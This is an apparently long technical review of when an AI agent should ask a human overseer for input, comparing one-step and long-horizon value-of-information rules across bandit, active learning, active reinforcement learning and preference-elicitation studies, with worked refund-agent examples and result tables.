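Keskin and Zeevi analyzed an agent that repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity and then acts as though the estimate were exact. They showed mathematically that fluctuations in the quantity are not enough to prevent incomplete learning. The agent escapes if the quantity drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate, because its observations then conflict with its estimate.

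These bandit agents see the results of their own choices, so whether they get stuck depends on chance. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that they can do well without deliberate exploration when there are enough options, because greedy choices then bring "free" exploration. The refund agent sees no results unless it asks, so with constant stakes it is certain to keep acting as it did at the start.

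### A one-step learner with an expert on call

*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, October 2026) compares one-step and long-run rules in a setting very close to that of an agent with an overseer. A program sorts a long stream of items into two classes, such as X-rays with and without signs of disease. For each item, it either gives its own answer, with a penalty of 1 if wrong, or asks an expert who is always right, with a penalty of $c$. It learns only from the items it sends to the expert.

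The program is a linear classifier. It divides the space of possible items with a flat boundary and classifies each item by which side it falls on. The expert's answers follow a boundary of the same type, and the items have a Gaussian distribution. When the expert's answer shows that the program would have been wrong, the program shifts its boundary, by more if the item was far on the wrong side. When each item has very many features, chance variations average out and the program's error rate follows a predictable course, so the researchers can calculate the results of any asking rule.

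The one-step rule is to ask when the probability of a mistake on the present item is at least $c$. Items near the boundary are the hardest to classify, so the program asks about those that fall within a certain margin of it. Let $z$ be an item's distance from the boundary in standard deviations, $\varepsilon$ the program's current error rate (below one half), and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The formula in the paper is then equivalent to asking when

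$$|z| \le \Phi^{-1}(1-c)\,\tan(\pi\varepsilon)$$

At the start, the program is no better than a coin toss on any item, so it asks about everything if $c$ is below one half. As its error rate falls, the margin shrinks. At a query cost of 0.3, the program asks about 40% of items when its error rate is 25%, about 14% when its error rate is 10%, and just over 1% when its error rate is 1%. Cui and colleagues show that, for one setting of the learning rate, the margin eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time since the start. The total numbers of queries and mistakes then grow only logarithmically.

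This one-step learner does not get stuck, because new items keep appearing close to the boundary. The program's predictions on those items are still little better than guesses, so asking is immediately worthwhile even when the program is accurate overall. In the refund example, every request is equally predictable, so no such items appear.

If the query cost is more than half a mistake, however, the one-step program never asks and guesses at random for the whole stream, because guessing produces only half a mistake per item on average. Cui and colleagues point out that a policy that looks further ahead could still ask, since each answer also prevents later mistakes. They analyze only lower query costs, so they do not measure how much the program would lose by never asking.

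To find a better rule, Cui and colleagues divided the stream into 50 periods, gave each its own range of distances within which the program asks, and adjusted all the ranges together to minimise the total cost of mistakes and queries. The ranges could have excluded the items closest to the boundary, but the optimised schedule included them for every combination of parameters they tried. The schedule therefore had the same form as the one-step rule, with a higher query rate early in the stream. Its total cost was lower than the one-step rule's, and the advantage grew with the query cost. They explain that at high query costs the one-step rule "queries too little" because it ignores the later mistakes that each answer prevents. The paper plots the size of the advantage but gives no numbers for it.

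The researchers have not proven that their schedules are the best possible. The optimisation problem has several local optima, and they report the best one they found from a few starting points. A better schedule could only increase the advantage over the one-step rule, so the one-step program loses at least the plotted gap in this model. It is less certain that the true optimum would have the same shape as the reported schedule.

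When the program has a fixed number of queries and only its final accuracy matters, the one-step rule makes the opposite error. It asks about too broad a range of items early on, because those answers bring large immediate improvements, and it runs out of queries before the stream ends. The optimised schedule is more selective from the beginning. The proof for streams of cases doesn't apply here, because it excludes shared limits on queries, such as a fixed budget.

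Cui and colleagues also tested a rule with a margin of $K/t$ on chest X-rays, using about 5,800 images for pneumonia and 7,100 for Covid-19. With the best $K$ chosen in hindsight, the rule compared well with four earlier methods tuned the same way. With the untuned $K$ that their theory gives for the one-step rule, it performed poorly because it asked too often. The theory assumes Gaussian data, and the X-ray data are not Gaussian, so a one-step rule that asks too little in the idealised model can still ask too much in practice.

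## When is the one-step rule right, and when does it ask too much?

The proof that a one-step agent errs only by asking too little depends on five assumptions, any of which can easily fail in a real deployment. Some violations make the one-step rule exactly right, and others make it ask too much.

### A limited supply of attention

Suppose an agent has one query left. An answer today would improve its decision by 0.5, an answer tomorrow would improve a different decision by 2.0, and the query cost is 0.4. The one-step agent asks today because 0.5 is more than 0.4. It gains 0.1 but has no query left for tomorrow, when asking would have gained it 1.6.

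To avoid this, the agent has to count what the query could earn later. Let $g$ be the gain on today's decision, and let $W(k)$ be the best expected total from later cases with $k$ queries left. If today's answer has no later use, asking is worthwhile only when

$$g - c > W(k) - W(k-1)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.6. If tomorrow's decision might not come up, the agent should multiply 1.6 by the probability that it will. It should therefore save the query whenever that probability is above 1/16, or about 6%.

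Being able to reuse an answer, by contrast, favors asking today. Suppose today's answer would also improve later decisions by 0.5 each. The agent should then ask today if the answer will serve at least five decisions in total. A one-step agent with a limit on queries can therefore ask when it should wait, or wait when it should ask, because it ignores later uses of both the answer and the query.

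The scarce resource can also be the time of one person who oversees several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this case. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact it needs. In every period it can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't need it, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Every unfinished task adds a penalty for delay, and there are separate penalties for searches, questions and answers. The agents never act on a guess, so they choose between asking and searching, not between asking and predicting. Each question concerns a different fact, so no answer can be reused.

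The researchers compared the optimal policy with a "singleton" policy, which values each agent's options as if that agent had the person to itself. The singleton policy plans each task to its end, so it is not short-sighted in the usual sense, but it leaves out the delay that one agent's question causes the others.

That delay is easy to calculate for two agents that have no other work and can't find their facts by searching. The person should answer the more urgent question first, and the other agent waits an extra $1/a$ periods on average, where $a$ is the probability that the person is available in a given period. If the person is available half the time and the less urgent task loses 1 per period, sharing the person adds an average loss of 2. Wang, Liu and Wang built a policy that calculates this loss for every pair of tasks and takes the total into account.

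Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the singleton policy used an average of 2.67 answers per set, compared with 2.55 for the optimal policy. Its total cost averaged only 1.24% above the optimum but was 21% above in the worst case. The excess grows with the number of agents. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy used 5.1 fewer answers than the singleton policy and reduced the total cost by 12.1%.

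Another experiment used four LLM agents on purchasing tasks. When the person was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, the singleton policy sent all four questions to the person, while the pairwise policy sent 3.0 on average and saved 11.2%. A search had a 24% chance of success, which was too low to justify the cost for that agent alone, but a successful search also freed the person for the other three agents. There were only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied a lot between them, though 11.2% is close to the 9.4% the model predicts. The saving was 2.5% or less when the search cost was low or the person was always available.

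An agent can't fix this by scoring its own question more carefully. In one of the paper's examples, the person should answer question A before question B when those are the only two tasks, but B before A when there is a third. No score that depends only on an agent's own task can produce both orders.

### Queries that make later ones worse

An overseer who gets tired of questions may answer later ones less carefully. Suppose an agent is 80% sure what its overseer wants, doing the right thing is worth 1, and the query cost is 0.1. A fully reliable answer is worth 0.2 to the agent, so asking today nets 0.1. An answer that is 90% reliable is worth only 0.1. Now suppose tomorrow's request matters ten times as much. If today's question makes the overseer hurry tomorrow, so that her reliability drops from 100% to 90%, the value of tomorrow's answer falls from 2 to 1. The one-step agent asks today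 and ends up 0.9 worse off.

How quickly real overseers tire is an empirical question, and the available models mostly leave fatigue out. Wang, Liu and Wang give the tenth question the same penalty as the first, treat every answer as correct, and used a script in place of the human in their LLM experiment. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, set the penalty for a pop-up question at $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not, so it depends on what the user is doing but not on how many pop-ups have already appeared. A designer who worries about fatigue would have to measure it, for instance by repeating old questions late in the day and comparing the answers.

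Asking can also affect which cases the agent gets to handle. Suppose an answer improves the present decision by 0.5 at a query cost of 0.4, and 19 later requests are worth 0.4 each to the agent even if it never asks again. If each question carries a 2% chance that the overseer loses patience and takes the work back, asking gains 0.1 now but loses at least 0.15 in expected later value. The one-step agent still asks because it counts only the gain on the present decision.

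### Corrections that arrive without a query

In the refund example, paying is worth +1 if the overseer approves and −5 if she doesn't, the query cost is 1, and the agent initially puts the probability of approval at 0.9. Nobody reviewed the payments in that example, but suppose the overseer checks each one and objects at once if she disapproves. The agent then learns her view on the first request whether or not it asks. Over twenty requests, an agent that pays first expects $0.4 + 19 \times 0.9 = 17.5$, while an agent that asks first expects 17. A query can improve only the first decision, so the one-step calculation is exactly right.

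Most overseers will miss some payments. If the overseer notices each unwanted payment with probability $r$, an agent that never asks makes on average

$$\frac{1-(1-r)^N}{r}$$

unwanted payments over $N$ requests when she disapproves. This number replaces $N$ in the break-even rule. At $r = 0.1$ and twenty requests it is 8.8, and asking at the start gains about 3.4 overall. At $r = 0.5$ it is 2, and asking only breaks even. An overseer who catches at least half of the bad payments leaves the agent no reason to ask in advance.

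In their survey of agents that take the initiative, Tang and colleagues count being ignored as feedback, alongside acceptance, rejection, correction and undoing. An agent should be careful about treating silence as approval, because the overseer may not have looked. If she notices half of the unwanted payments, silence after the first payment raises the probability that she approves from 0.9 to only about 0.95.

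Free feedback can also lead a one-step agent to ask too much. Suppose a query gets a yes or no about one customer, which gives no information about the next. If the agent decides for itself, the overseer reviews the decision and explains her whole policy. The query cost is 0.4 and the answer about each customer is worth 0.5, so the one-step agent asks every time, never receives the explanation, and ends with 10 over twenty requests. An agent that acts once on its prediction expects 17.5.

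Feedback that follows only one of the possible actions may not help at all. Suppose the agent starts at a 0.8 probability of approval, its best action is to decline, and the overseer never hears about declined customers. Knowing the overseer's view is worth 0.8 per request, less than the original query cost of 1. The one-step agent therefore declines all twenty requests and gets 0, while asking once would have brought 15. The overseer is ready to correct bad payments, but this makes no difference because the agent never makes a payment.

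Variety among the cases can solve this problem. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a bandit in which each case comes with a list of features $X$, such as a patient's medical record. The payoff of each option is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, with different unknown weights for each option. A greedy agent estimates the weights from the results so far and picks the option with the highest predicted payoff. With two options, it picks the first when $X^\top u > 0$, where $u$ is the difference between the two sets of estimated weights. The condition that makes this work is *covariate diversity*:

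$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 > 0 \quad \text{for every } u$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is above zero only if the cases vary in every direction. The condition therefore requires that the cases the agent assigns to each option vary, whatever it currently believes. In the refund example, an agent that distrusts late requests would still pay a few of them because the customer has a long record or the sum is tiny, and it would learn about late requests in general from the overseer's reactions to those payments.

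The proof relies on each option getting at least a fixed share of the cases, and on those cases being varied. Information about each option then grows in proportion to time, and the estimates converge on the true weights. After that, the agent makes mistakes only on cases where the two options are almost equally good. With two options, its total expected loss grows as the logarithm of the number of cases, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

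Bastani and colleagues also show that with more options, or without this variety, the greedy agent succeeds only with some probability. They propose starting greedily and switching to deliberate exploration if a statistical test shows that the estimates are not improving fast enough. They cite later work by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

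The weighted-sum assumption matters too. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* concludes that greedy choice seems to succeed only with both varied cases and a formula with a limited number of unknowns. If the agent knows only that similar cases have similar payoffs, greedy choice fails on almost all problems, even with varied cases.

All these results assume that the agent sees the payoff of whatever it does, but an agent that learns only from queries sees a payoff only when it asks. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation, with a cost for each query. Acting without querying gives such an agent no data, so its estimates don't change however much the cases vary. Variety can still help by producing cases uncertain enough that a query is immediately worthwhile, as it did for the classifier that Cui and colleagues analyzed. But that works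 only if the query cost is low enough for some single case to justify a query.

### Overseers who change their minds

If the overseer's view can change, an old answer gradually becomes no better than a guess. Suppose that before each new refund request there is some chance that she reconsiders without the agent noticing, and that after reconsidering she approves with the usual probability of 0.9. The table shows what one answer at the start is worth over twenty requests, before subtracting the query cost of 1.

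| Chance of reconsidering before each request | Value of one answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.85 |

At 50%, a "no" stops affecting the agent's decisions by the fourth later request, because she has probably changed her mind by then. The answer isn't worth a query however long the deployment lasts, so the one-step agent is right not to ask. This kind of drift doesn't make the one-step rule ask too much, because it happens whether or not the agent asks, but a long-run rule that ignores drift and values the answer at 10 will ask too much.

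Views can also change back. In their work on discarding and recalling samples, Kapoor and Horvitz explain how BusyBody can set aside old replies and bring them back later. The system uses a buffer of the five most recent situations as a picture of the present context. Let $J$ be the expected loss from misclassifying those situations. For every old reply the system calculates

$$\mathrm{VOF} = J - J_{\text{without the reply}}, \qquad \mathrm{VOR} = J - J_{\text{with the reply}}$$

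VOF is the value of forgetting a reply that is in use, and VOR is the value of recalling one from storage. The system moves a reply to storage when forgetting it would lower the expected loss, and brings it back when recalling it would do so. Neither step requires anything from the user, who has already answered the question.

They tested this on two weeks of recorded data from each of two people. For a program manager, the number of questions fell from 109 to 35 and the total loss from questions and errors fell from $316 to $172. For a developer, questions fell from 39 to 12 and the loss from $77 to $34. Accuracy rose slightly for the manager, from 66% to 68%, and fell for the developer, from 89% to 86%. Two people is a small sample, but questions and losses fell substantially for both. The version that couldn't forget probably asked many of its questions to outweigh replies that no longer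 applied.

### Expecting uses that never come

A long-run calculation multiplies the gain from an answer by the expected number of uses, so it also multiplies any error in that number. In the refund example, an agent that asks when only one request is coming loses 0.5, while an agent that fails to ask when twenty are coming forgoes 9. When the losses are this uneven, an agent that is unsure how often it will use the answer should lean towards asking.

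Asking about every unknown can lower net utility when there are many possible questions and most of them don't matter. Wang and colleagues studied web agents that serve one user over many tasks, and included an agent that asks about everything it doesn't know. Over ten tasks, its net utility was 4.918, compared with 6.289 for an agent that asked nothing. Its better choices added 0.97, but its 13.5 questions per user carried penalties of 2.35 for effort and disclosure. Almost three quarters of the questions didn't help with any of the tasks.

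An agent that asked a language model which facts were most worth knowing did little better. It asked 11.3 questions and scored 5.631, still below the score for asking nothing. It learned all the "distractors", attributes such as a favourite colour that look personal but never affect a task.

These results depend on the number of tasks. Among users with at least one preference worth asking about only if the answer is reused, asking everything trailed asking nothing by 1.30 over 10 tasks but by only 0.28 over 20, though the two groups of users were not identical. With enough tasks, asking everything would probably outperform asking nothing, but it would still include questions whose answers no task needs.

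The effort a question takes matters more when a method counts later uses of the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for effort from their long-run method, it asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net utility fell from 6.755 to 6.498. The one-step rule, which ignores later uses but includes the penalty, scored 6.664. Even with the penalty, 39% of the long-run method's questions were useless, compared with 31% for the one-step rule and 3% for a planner that knew the answers and the future tasks.

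Errors about the overseer can cancel the advantage of a more elaborate rule in the same way. When Wang, Liu and Wang underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the pairwise policy's cost averaged 0.74% above the optimum and the singleton policy's averaged 0.53% above. In the worst case, the gaps were 10.3% for the pairwise policy and 5.8% for the singleton policy.

### Deciding what to ask and when to ask it

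An agent that counts later uses of an answer can wait until the first use to ask. In the seat preference example, suppose asking has a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer gains 0.05 per flight booking. There is an even chance that the user will book four flights, and otherwise they will never fly. Asking now is worth $0.5 \times 0.20 - 0.15 = -0.05$. An agent that waits for the first booking, and can tell from it that three more will follow, expects $0.5 \times (0.20 - 0.15) = 0.025$. Waiting makes the question worthwhile because the agent asks only the users who fly. A one-step agent doesn't ask even at the first booking, because it counts only that booking's gain of 0.05, which is less than the penalty.

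Tang and colleagues use the term "option value of waiting" for what an agent gains by keeping a decision open. By waiting, the agent can learn whether it really needs an answer, and it may find one another way. A later answer also has less time to go out of date before the agent uses it.

Wang and colleagues treat the value of a question and its timing as separate choices, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Over 20 tasks, their long-run method acquired 159 preferences that were justified only by reuse, 92 of them before any task could use them. The planner that knew the future never needed to ask in advance. The long-run method had to guess which tasks would come, so asking early may have led it to ask more useless questions.

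Waiting to ask can be a mistake when the answer takes time to arrive. In the model of Wang, Liu and Wang, an agent with nothing else to do should often search the records before asking the person. If it has one unit of other work left, it may do better to ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works. When the person is available half the time and there is a 50% chance that the records hold the fact, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% with this extra work.

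## How can an agent estimate the long-run value of a query?

An agent can in principle calculate the long-run value of a query exactly, by working backwards from its last decision. Let $V_t(b)$ again be the value of the best action on case $t$ at belief $b$, and let $W_t(b)$ be the highest total the agent can expect from case $t$ to the last case, $N$. If it can send at most one query per case, then

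$$W_t(b) = \max\Big\{\underbrace{V_t(b) + W_{t+1}(b)}_{\text{act}},\;\; \underbrace{-c + \sum_y p(y \mid b)\,\big[V_t(b_y) + W_{t+1}(b_y)\big]}_{\text{ask}}\Big\}$$

with $W_{N+1} = 0$. An equation like this, which defines the value of a choice now through the value of the best choices after it, is a *Bellman equation*. Solving it from the last case back to the first is *dynamic programming*.

Suppose an agent faces three late refunds at the original stakes, with a 0.9 probability of approval. Working backwards gives $W_3(0.9) = 0.4$ and $W_2(0.9) = 0.8$. On the first request, acting is worth $0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2$ and asking is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$, so the agent should ask.

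This is easy because the agent can hold only three beliefs: 0.9, certain approval and certain disapproval. Suppose instead that it has $K$ standard ways to handle a complaint and doesn't know how often each satisfies the overseer. Its belief then depends on $2K$ counts, the numbers of times the overseer has approved and disapproved of each way. Over $n$ steps, the number of possible beliefs is on the order of $n^{2K}$. With 100 steps, there are about 4.6 million possible beliefs for two ways, which a computer can handle, but about 47 trillion for five. Practical methods therefore approximate the equation, and they differ in what they leave out.

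### When the agent sees rewards only at a cost

In *active reinforcement learning*, as Krueger and colleagues define it, an agent chooses an action at every step and whether to see the resulting reward, at a penalty of $c$. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. In the refund example the overseer answers before the agent acts, but here the agent sees the reward only after acting, so the information can improve only later choices. A one-step agent therefore never asks to see it.

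Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that several standard methods for exploring an unfamiliar environment also fail here. Optimistic methods add a bonus to uncertain rewards and then plan as though the inflated values were known. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and plans as though it were the real one. Under either method, the agent treats the rewards as known, so it has no reason to give up reward to observe them and never queries. An agent that learns by trial and error learns not to query, because every action yields $c$ less reward with a query than without.

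When the agent faces the same set of options at every step, the best policy is to query for some number of steps and then never again, so the agent only needs to work out when to stop. If a query isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile at the next step either, because the agent will have the same information and less time to use the answer.

Krueger and colleagues propose the *mind-changing cost heuristic* for this. The agent queries as long as

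$$c\,\hat{m} < \alpha\,\hat{R}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the total loss the agent expects, by its own beliefs, if it commits to its current favourite for all the remaining steps. This is the value of perfect information about those steps. $\hat{m}$ is a rough estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for a rival option to draw level with the favourite:

$$\hat{m} = \max\Big\{1,\; \Big\lceil 2 \min_i \big((T_i + 1)\,\hat{\Delta}_i\big)^2 \Big\rceil\Big\}$$

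where $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has observed rival $i$ and $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is the estimated gap between that rival and the favourite. The expression in the inner brackets is roughly the number of extra successes the rival needs. The square is there because a random run of successes and failures takes about that many steps to drift so far.

Suppose the closest rival has nine observations and trails by 0.2. Then $\hat{m} = 2 \times (10 \times 0.2)^2 = 8$, and at a query cost of 2 the left-hand side is 16. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that expects to lose 0.03 per step by committing now should keep querying if 1,000 steps remain ($\hat{R} = 30$) but stop if 400 remain ($\hat{R} = 12$).

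The heuristic considers a run of queries long enough to change the agent's mind, so it avoids the problem of single answers that look worthless. But it compares the most the agent could gain from querying with close to the minimum number of queries needed for useful information. Eight queries will often leave the agent's favourite unchanged and will almost never provide perfect information. Someone has to choose the constant $\alpha$ to compensate for this error.

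In tests over 10,000 steps with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best of three alternatives, but it was more robust to the change in query cost. Two of the alternatives sometimes did badly because they ignore the query cost. In a problem with six options, the heuristic did slightly better than a stopping time fixed in advance, and its results depended much less on the chosen setting.

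In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) combine similar quantities but learn the weights from experience. Their agent decides how long to think before it answers, and each step of thinking has a cost, so the problem has the same form as deciding how many queries to send before one decision. They point out that the improvement from the best sequence of steps lies between the one-step value of information and the value of perfect information. Their program estimates it as a weighted mixture of the two, minus a multiple of the cost of one step.

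In a simple yes/no prediction task they could also compute the exact value, and they fitted the mixture to it. When a step cost 0.001, the best fit was

$$0.76 \times \text{perfect} + 0.46 \times \text{one-step} - 4.5 \times \text{cost}$$

When the penalty per step was 0.1, the weight on perfect information fell to zero and the formula became the one-step rule. So the one-step rule was accurate when the penalty was high and very little information was worth gathering, but poor when the penalty was low. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the optimum at every penalty level, and it beat the one-step rule by 7–36% wherever the optimal policy made more than one observation.

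### Simulating the whole deployment

An agent can also estimate the value of a query policy by simulating it. Krueger and colleagues do this with *simulated query rollouts*. The agent draws possible environments from its beliefs, simulates the rest of the deployment in each one under a few candidate policies, and adopts the policy with the best average result. Each candidate has the form "query each action the first $N$ times", so the agent only has to choose $N$. If it repeats the simulation at the start of every episode, $N$ adjusts to the time left.

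A single $N$ treats every action alike, which is wasteful when the agent has to take some actions whatever it learns. In chess, for instance, every game starts from the same position, so there is no point in paying to find out how good that position is. A second method therefore gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ its own number of queries:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \mathrm{VOI}(s,a)}{c}$$

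$E$ is the number of episodes left, $\mathrm{VOI}(s,a)$ is the gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, and $k$ sets how readily the agent queries. With $k = 1$, the result exceeds 1 exactly when a query is worthwhile under the break-even rule. If knowing a reward adds 0.01 per episode, 4,096 episodes remain and a query costs 10, the agent queries about four times.

The researchers ran both methods for 4,096 episodes in small artificial environments. The second did better, as intended, in an environment where most states were unavoidable. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned higher rewards than the simulation method but lost more than that gain by querying too much. It also queried relatively little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. The researchers had estimated each value from a single sampled environment, and in many samples the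 information was useless. An agent can therefore consider rewards over the whole horizon and still ask late because its estimates are noisy.

Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues think this was probably because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were too optimistic. They warn that the experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

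### Tree search

Schulze and Evans approximate the Bellman equation with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. They start from an existing algorithm, BAMCP. At every step, it samples a possible world from the agent's beliefs, simulates a future in that world and adds the result to a tree of possible histories. Beyond the edge of the tree, a simple learner picks the actions in a quick simulated run, or *rollout*. As the number of simulations grows, the agent's choices converge on the best policy.

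BAMCP plans to the end of the deployment, but with a realistic number of simulations it queries far too little, much as a one-step agent does. Schulze and Evans describe a "vicious circle" in which the simple learner improves only when the agent queries in the real world, but the agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher rewards. Simulated queries lead to higher rewards only if the learner makes good use of the answers, and an untrained learner does not. For example, even after an option pays off ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout is still just as likely to choose the other option, so the information appears useless.

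Their own algorithm, BAMCP++, makes two changes. First, the learner also trains on the answers it receives inside each simulation, so it starts to choose the option that turned out well. Second, the algorithm averages several rollouts before deciding which branches to explore, so a few unlucky ones don't rule out querying.

They first tested it on two options that pay off 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5 and 200,000 simulations per step. For deployments longer than 15 steps, BAMCP++ performed close to an agent that knew the better option from the start but was charged for three queries, while BAMCP performed closer to random choice. With 30 steps, the best policy always queries at first, but BAMCP almost never did.

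BAMCP++ still had trouble with short deployments. At 12 steps, the best policy queries, but BAMCP++ often failed to. Querying is worthwhile in such a short deployment only if the agent makes nearly flawless use of the answer, and in most simulated futures that begin with a query, it doesn't. At 15 steps, the search's estimated value was still higher for not querying than for querying after 100,000 simulations.

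Larger tasks gave mixed results. The table shows average total rewards after subtracting query costs. "Query first N" queries the first $N$ observations of every action. In the "late fork", the agent's only real choice comes after several forced moves, so only the last step is worth a query. In the "early fork", the choice comes first and every later reward matters.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Query first N | Mind-changing cost |
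|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late fork (4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late fork (4), 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early fork (5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early fork (5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ fell behind on the longer deployments, where early queries should be most valuable. Schulze and Evans explain that its search tree grows with the horizon, but they kept the number of simulations fixed. The simple rule improved as the horizon grew because the agent had more time to use what it learned from indiscriminate early queries. They add that their tasks suited this rule, since no action needed many more observations than another. The mind-changing cost heuristic did badly even when they tuned it separately for each type of task, and without tuning it queried far too much.

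### Planning before the conversation starts

BAMCP++ plans during deployment, whereas the method in Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) does most of its computation before the conversation starts. In Boutilier's setting, a system must make one decision for a user and can first ask about her preferences. The Bellman equation has the form given above, except that the process ends with the decision. Boutilier fits a formula to the value of each type of question across many possible beliefs, so the system can use it to choose a good question whatever its initial beliefs.

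He gives an example in which a one-step agent asks nothing. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring ones, worth about 0.95 each to her, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. The agent doesn't know which pair she likes. It can pick any neighbouring pair and get one of the two at random, or it can pick a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. Without any information, a pair is worth 0.35 on average, so the agent should pick the safe outcome.

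Suppose the system asks whether she likes outcome 2 and she says yes. She must like either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. If the system picks 1 and 2, it gets 0.95 in the first case and an average of 0.5 in the second, or 0.725 overall. That is just below the safe option's 0.75, so the system still chooses the safe option. After a "no", its best pair is worth 0.5. No single question changes the decision, but with reliable answers, at most three questions will identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95. At Boutilier's query cost of 0.02 per question, the system gains 0.20 for a total query cost of at most 0.06.

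With four outcomes, the main part of the fitting took 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. The system then chose each question in a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes, each step of the calculation took nearly eight times as long. The fitted values were also rough. The system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and it sometimes kept asking after it knew enough to decide, which a one-step agent with accurate beliefs doesn't do.

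### Many decisions, one query

Boutilier's system plans many questions for one decision. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, instead describes an agent, such as a robotic vehicle, that makes a long series of moves for a human operator. The agent values a query by its effect on all of those moves but assumes that it will never learn anything else. This method belongs in the bottom left cell of the table in the first section.

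Let $\pi_b$ be the agent's best plan at belief $b$, and $V_M(\pi)$ the long-run value of plan $\pi$ if the world is $M$. The gain from answer $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Gain}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b_y}\big[V_M(\pi_{b_y})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b_y}\big[V_M(\pi_b)\big]$$

Both terms use the updated belief $b_y$, so if the operator says that the road ahead is worse than the agent thought, the agent expects less from any plan, but the answer is still useful if it leads the agent to a better plan. *Expected Myopic Gain* is the average of this gain over the possible answers. The agent subtracts each query's cost from its Expected Myopic Gain and sends the query with the highest result, if that result is positive. The method is optimal if the agent can send exactly one query, immediately, and never changes its plan again.

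The researchers relaxed each of these conditions in two toy environments, a small tree of choices and a grid of nine squares. When the agent could send two queries, choosing them one after the other did about as well as the best pair fixed in advance. It did slightly better in two of four tests (2.31 to 2.13 in one) and slightly worse in the other two (1.17 to 1.25 in one). The comparison leaves out plans in which the second query depends on the answer to the first, which could do better than either method.

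The estimate was less reliable for deciding whether to ask at all. In the tree, the agent expected its best query to add 0.0212. The query added only 0.0164 when the agent unexpectedly received one other randomly chosen answer, and 0.0121 when it received two. At a query cost of 0.015, the agent would have asked in the last case and ended up worse off. An agent that counts later decisions but ignores later information can therefore ask too many queries.

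The researchers also added a rule that postpones the query until some answer would change the agent's next move. This raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about where moves lead in the grid, because the agent could wait to see which dangerous square it was near. It made no difference for questions about rewards.

### Learning from past users

All the methods for overseers and users described so far need a prior, an explicit starting belief about what the person might want. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prior with neural networks trained on past conversations, for systems that recommend films or music. From the questions and answers so far, a network predicts how the user will answer the next question and how much she will like the eventual recommendation. The system can use these predictions to look one question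 ahead or to search over sequences of questions.

The learned predictions did as well as explicit probability models or better, and they were usually faster. The case for planning further ahead was weaker. Exhaustive search gave better recommendations than Monte Carlo tree search, but it was feasible beyond one step only on the smallest dataset, which had 18 film genres to ask about. With 100 attributes and yes/no answers, looking two questions ahead already means about 40,000 branches. On the larger datasets, checking every question one step ahead therefore seems to have been better than a partial search over longer sequences. The users were simulated. Asking carried no penalty, so the experiment tests which questions to ask, not when to stop.

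*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of one-step and longer planning. In its task, a program must classify something, such as a patient, and can buy facts about it one at a time. The paper's method trains a policy on entire sequences of purchases, so the policy learns to value an early fact for the later ones it makes useful. The paper compares this method with three one-step methods, among others, on four synthetic datasets built to reward planning and eight real ones. Scores combine accuracy with the amount spent, and higher is better.

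| | Planning ahead | Best one-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, policy decides when to stop | 0.894 | 0.664 |
| Real data, policy decides when to stop | 0.705 | 0.682 |
| Synthetic data, fixed budget | 0.667 | 0.480 |
| Real data, fixed budget | 0.689 | 0.686 |

The planning policy's advantage was small on the real data and almost disappeared with a fixed budget. On a diabetes dataset, it learned to check a patient's age first and order an expensive triglyceride test only for some patients, while a one-step method ordered the test immediately. The one-step method scored slightly higher (0.557 to 0.545, well within the variation between runs), even though the planning policy's procedure looks better.

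The authors expect planning ahead to help little or not at all when facts contribute separately to the prediction, when the best next purchase hardly depends on what earlier ones reveal, or when all facts cost about the same. Planning matters when facts are informative only together, when one fact shows which other fact to buy, or when a cheap fact can show that an expensive one is unnecessary. For example, an overseer's answer to "do you have a fixed policy on this?" shows which question to ask next.

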